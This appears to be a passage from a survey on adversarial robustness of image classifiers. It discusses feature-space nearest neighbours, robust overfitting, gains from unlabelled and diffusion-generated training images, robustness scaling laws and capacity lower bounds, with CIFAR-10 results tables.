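Nearest-neighbour classification is far more accurate on a network's features than on pixels. Park and colleagues applied it to features of CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on ℓ∞ adversarial examples of size 8/255 made against the network that computes the features.

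| Training of the network | Neighbours, unaltered | Network, unaltered | Neighbours, attacked | Network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 92.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, as in Mądry and colleagues | 81.8% | 83.8% | 47.8% | 49.2% |
| Park and colleagues' own method | 83.0% | 91.0% | 53.8% | 57.8% |

The paper's own method trains the features so that attacked images stay close to their own class and far from other classes. In every row, the neighbour rule is no more robust than the network that supplies its features. An attack designed for the neighbour rule could lower its measured robustness further.

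Deep K-nearest neighbours, proposed by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel in 2018, finds an image's neighbours at several layers of a network and checks whether their labels agree. In 2019, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner designed a gradient attack on this method that was much more effective than earlier ones. The neighbour search has no useful gradient, but an attacker can use the network's gradients to move an image's features towards those of training images from another class.

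The density condition also applies to features, but there it guarantees robustness only to changes in the features. Suppose that a classifier withstands any feature change smaller than m, and that a pixel change of size t can change the features by up to L·t. The classifier is then guaranteed to withstand pixel changes smaller than m/L. With m = 0.5 and L = 100, that limit is only 0.005. L can be very large for ordinary networks, which explains how a nearest-neighbour classifier on features can be 93% accurate and still have no robustness.

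A stable feature map, such as one with L = 1, preserves the full guarantee. But it can't move classes farther apart than they are in pixels, so for CIFAR-10 the reach in feature space is still at most 1.42, and any improvement must come from a finer cover. For attacks of size 0.5, the map would have to bring every image within 1.8 of a training image of its class, compared with an average distance of at least 9.9 in pixels, while keeping the classes as far apart as before. It would have to remove differences in brightness, position and background without becoming sensitive to small attacks. Learning such a map from a limited number of images is much the same problem as training a robust network.

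## What more data has done for adversarial training

Image sets fall far short of the density conditions, yet adversarially trained networks label most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. They still seem short of data. Long training on only the original 50,000 images makes them worse on new images, and extra training images prevent this. Robust accuracy keeps rising with more training images, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

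### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% on test images shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the procedure first reduces its step size. After that, the robust loss on the training images kept falling, but robust test accuracy fell too, and ended at 48.6%. They called this robust overfitting, and found it on every data set they tried. (CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes.)

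| Data set and attack | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Ordinary networks rarely have this problem, so researchers usually train them for as long as they can. For adversarial training, the simplest remedy is to stop early, when robust accuracy on a few held-out images peaks. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that TRADES had reported against the same attack. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from the choice of when to stop training.

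Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights and altering the training images in two ways, but only adding more images clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 extra images, a small network's best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Wider networks also overfitted, but they were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, so an excess of weights does not explain the decline in robustness.

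*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* proves that, for well-separated classes, infinitely many large networks have almost no robust training error and still do well on new data. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that training finds them.

Some training balls also seem to contribute very little to robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues identified the CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack of just 0.8/255. Shrinking the balls around these images to that radius, or to zero, hardly changed the network's final robustness, while doing the same to the balls around all the other images reduced it significantly.

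### Unlabelled images

A robust classifier must give the same label throughout the neighbourhood of an input. A network can learn to do this from guessed labels, as long as most of them are right. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this works in the Gaussian model, where robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

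Their method, self-training, averages yx over a few labelled examples to get a first classifier, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then averages yx over those. Suppose the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones is c. The wrong labels cancel part of the signal, so the new average is about cθ plus noise. The average is shorter but points in almost the same direction, and the classifier depends only on direction. Keeping the noise equally small relative to the signal takes 1/c² times as many examples.

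If the first classifier is wrong a third of the time, c = 1/3 and training takes nine times as many examples, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, training takes only 4% more. In the earlier Gaussian example with 100 million dimensions, robust learning took 208 labelled examples. One labelled example and about 217 unlabelled ones would also be enough.

If only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, Carmon and colleagues' analysis requires ten times as many relevant inputs as when all the inputs are relevant, and so a hundred times as many inputs in total.

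A 2019 study used a classifier to select 500,000 images similar to those in CIFAR-10 from a collection of 80 million small photographs. An ordinarily trained network labelled them, and a second network then trained with TRADES on these and CIFAR-10's own 50,000 labelled images. It reached a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the 50,000 alone. AutoAttack later lowered the 62.5% to 59.5%. When the second network trained on the same 550,000 images without attacks, it had 96.4% ordinary accuracy but no robustness, so extra data do not replace adversarial training.

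Labels for the extra images added little. On SVHN, 531,000 extra images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and using the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled images.

### Generated images

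Some tasks lack large collections of similar photographs, so researchers turned to image generators. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for networks of one design.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
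|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images, which is strong evidence that it comes from a shortage of data. Beyond that point, more images help little, partly because every network gets the same amount of training. Each network processes 20 million images in total, counting repeats, and about 14 million of these are generated, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused.

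Longer training helps once there are enough images. With 20 million generated images, six times as much training raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the training slightly lowered even the best result. A larger network trained with 50 million images reached 70.7% robust accuracy in 2023, and 84.9% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5.

The quality of the generated images matters too. Wang and colleagues measured it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Training with a million generated images gave a robust accuracy of 57.8% when their FID was 35.5 and 63.4% when it was 1.8.

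### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 networks to find out how robustness depends on network size, the number of generated images and their quality. For a network with p weights, n training images and an FID of 1.65, their main fit is approximately

loss = 0.56 + 6.69/p^0.24 + 7.53/n^0.23,

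robust accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 · loss.

Their best network, the 2024 entry at the top of the RobustBench list, has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct generated images. The formula predicts a robust accuracy of 73.7%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. (The fit uses a slightly weaker attack, which typically gives results about one point higher.)

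The fit also gives a rough breakdown of the remaining 26 points of robust error.

| Source of error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Limited number of images | 5.6 |
| Limited network size | 4.4 |
| Differences between generated and real images | 6.1 |
| Error left with unlimited perfect images and unlimited size | 10.2 |

By this estimate, the shortage of data lowers robust accuracy slightly more than the shortage of capacity does, and imperfect images lower it about as much as either. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the leading network of 2023 was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy.

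The formula treats network size and data as separate, which is not quite right. Small networks trained on very many images did worse than it predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out when fitting it. Wang and colleagues also saw robust accuracy on the training images fall as they added generated ones. A network that needs more data at 50,000 images can therefore be too small to fit 50 million.

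### What each tenfold increase has bought

The next table compares the gains in percentage points. The first column of gains comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments, which kept the amount of training fixed. The second comes from the fitted formula, which describes networks that see each image about once, so ten times the data also means ten times the training.

| Increase in generated images | Gain with fixed training | Gain with training in proportion |
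|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 7.1 | |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 1.3 | |
| 5 million to 50 million | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 50 million to 500 million | | 3.9 |
| 500 million to 5 billion | | 2.3 (extrapolated) |

The columns differ by more than six points for the step from 5 to 50 million images. A good part of the data effect in the scaling law may therefore come from longer training, although longer training helps only when there are enough images.

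The fitted rate lies between the statistical and geometric predictions. The table shows how much of each quantity remains when n increases tenfold.

| Quantity | Remaining share |
|---|---|
| Error bound of order v/n, if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust | 10% |
| Excess error bound of order √(v/n), if none is | 32% |
| Data term in the fitted loss | 59% |
| Cover radius for k = 20 | 89% |

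These are different quantities, so the comparison does not test either theory. The statistical bounds are limits for the hardest distribution, and the cover radius describes the worst-covered point, but the loss is an average. Both theories also assume that the examples come from the true distribution, and generated images do not.

The networks do far better than coverage alone would allow. With k = 20, using a thousand times as many real images would reduce the average distance to the nearest training image only from about 9.9 to 7.0, which is still far above the limit in either density condition.

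### The estimated ceiling

According to the main fit, even a network of unlimited size with unlimited perfect images would reach only about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which implies about 87%. Both numbers are extrapolations well beyond any network trained so far. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 700 million times as many as their best network used.

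To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. The study classed 727 images as invalid because too few of the four viewers could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

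The agreement between 90% and 90.5% is suggestive, but three people from one research group are a small sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

If the finding holds, the classes in CIFAR-10 may be much closer together than the training images suggest. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into one that people see as a dog, and such pictures belong to the data manifold, then the reach is below the attack radius. No amount of data could then give full robustness, even though the distances between training images of different classes suggest that it is possible.

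### How much capacity robustness requires

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a lower bound on network size for two concentric spheres in d dimensions. It applies to ReLU networks, the kind Melamed and colleagues studied. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear in each, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, at most one per region.

Let m be the radius of the sphere midway between the two classes. To withstand attacks of size ρ − τ, the boundary must stay within τ of this middle sphere. By Pythagoras, a flat piece that fits in this shell has a radius of at most √(4τm). Together the pieces must have at least the area of the shell's inner surface, which has radius m − τ. Dividing this area by the largest possible area of one piece gives

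regions ≥ 2√π · Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) · ( (m − τ)²/(4τm) )^((d−1)/2),

where the ratio of gamma functions is about √(d/2). The published formula has m/(4τ) in the last bracket, because the proof uses m as the radius of the inner surface.

For spheres of radius 1 and 3 and ε = 0.9, the bound is 7 regions in the plane, about 6,800 in 10 dimensions and 6 × 10³³ in 100 dimensions. It restricts network size much less, since u units in one hidden layer can create up to 2ᵘ regions when u is not much larger than d. In 100 dimensions, it rules out only single-layer networks with fewer than 113 units. For ε below about 0.66, the last bracket is less than 1, so the bound is not useful in high dimensions.

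Under Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness, a network that fits noisy labels on n inputs of d dimensions, and whose output still changes slowly with its input, needs at least on the order of nd weights. The law holds for a broad class of data distributions. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. For 500 million images it is 1.5 trillion, about 4,000 times the size of the best network. But the law applies to networks that fit the noise in their labels, and a network that sees most images only once or twice has little chance to do so.

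More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to robustness on new data. They consider predictors with outputs between −1 and 1, measured by squared error. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the training error is T and the label noise has variance s². An attack of size ε moves a prediction by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√T + Lε)². On new data, no predictor has an error below s². The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

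s² − (√T + Lε)².

For example, if the labels are 1 or −1 and 10% of them are wrong, s² is 0.36. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, a predictor that fits every label exactly has a gap of at least 0.32. A smooth predictor that fits noise thus looks robust on its training set but can't be equally good on new data, which is one way robust overfitting could arise.

More and colleagues then show that fitting below the noise level requires L to be at least of order n^(1/d), the same order as for training without attacks. For predictors with small loss, a finer version of the bound also depends on ε. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound barely constrains L for images. Even for data that fill a flat 20-dimensional subspace, n^(1/d) would be only 1.7. The result also doesn't prove that adding weights closes the gap.

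### What generated images can add to coverage

A generator trained on 50,000 images has no information about the data manifold beyond those images and what its designers built in. The Gaussian model gives an extreme example. Suppose we estimate the centre of each class from n examples and then generate new examples around the estimated centres. The average of the generated examples approaches the estimated centre, not the true one, so even a million of them don't reduce the estimate's error. Unlabelled real examples do reduce it, because each one carries new information about the true centres.

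A generator and a classifier trained one after the other on the same n examples together form a single learner with n examples. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learner, so it applies to this pair with the original n, however many images the generator produces.

Generated images can still help adversarial training because it evidently makes poor use of its data. A diffusion model can combine the shapes, colours and backgrounds of its training images into new images, which add training balls where there were none. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

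Parts of the manifold that the original images miss are harder to fill. If no training example falls on some arc of a circle, a generator may complete the circle because its design favours smooth shapes, but the data do not confirm that the arc belongs to the class. FID compares overall statistics, so a low score does not rule out such gaps. Filtering may widen them. For their sets of one million images, Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class, which probably removed many unusual images. Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that adversarial examples are common where data are sparse.

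Results on Tiny ImageNet show how much the generator's training data matter. Without generated images, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.6%. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised it to 23.4%. Adding a million from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet, which includes the Tiny ImageNet photographs, raised it to 31.3% instead. Some of this difference may come from the quality of the second generator, but that generator was also trained on many more real images.

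Each mislabelled generated image puts a ball with the wrong label into the training set, and generated images slightly off the manifold weaken the guarantee in the same way as noisy training points. In addition to using generated images, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. This consistently improved robustness across data sets, so the diffusion model had evidently learned something useful that the classifier did not get from the images alone.
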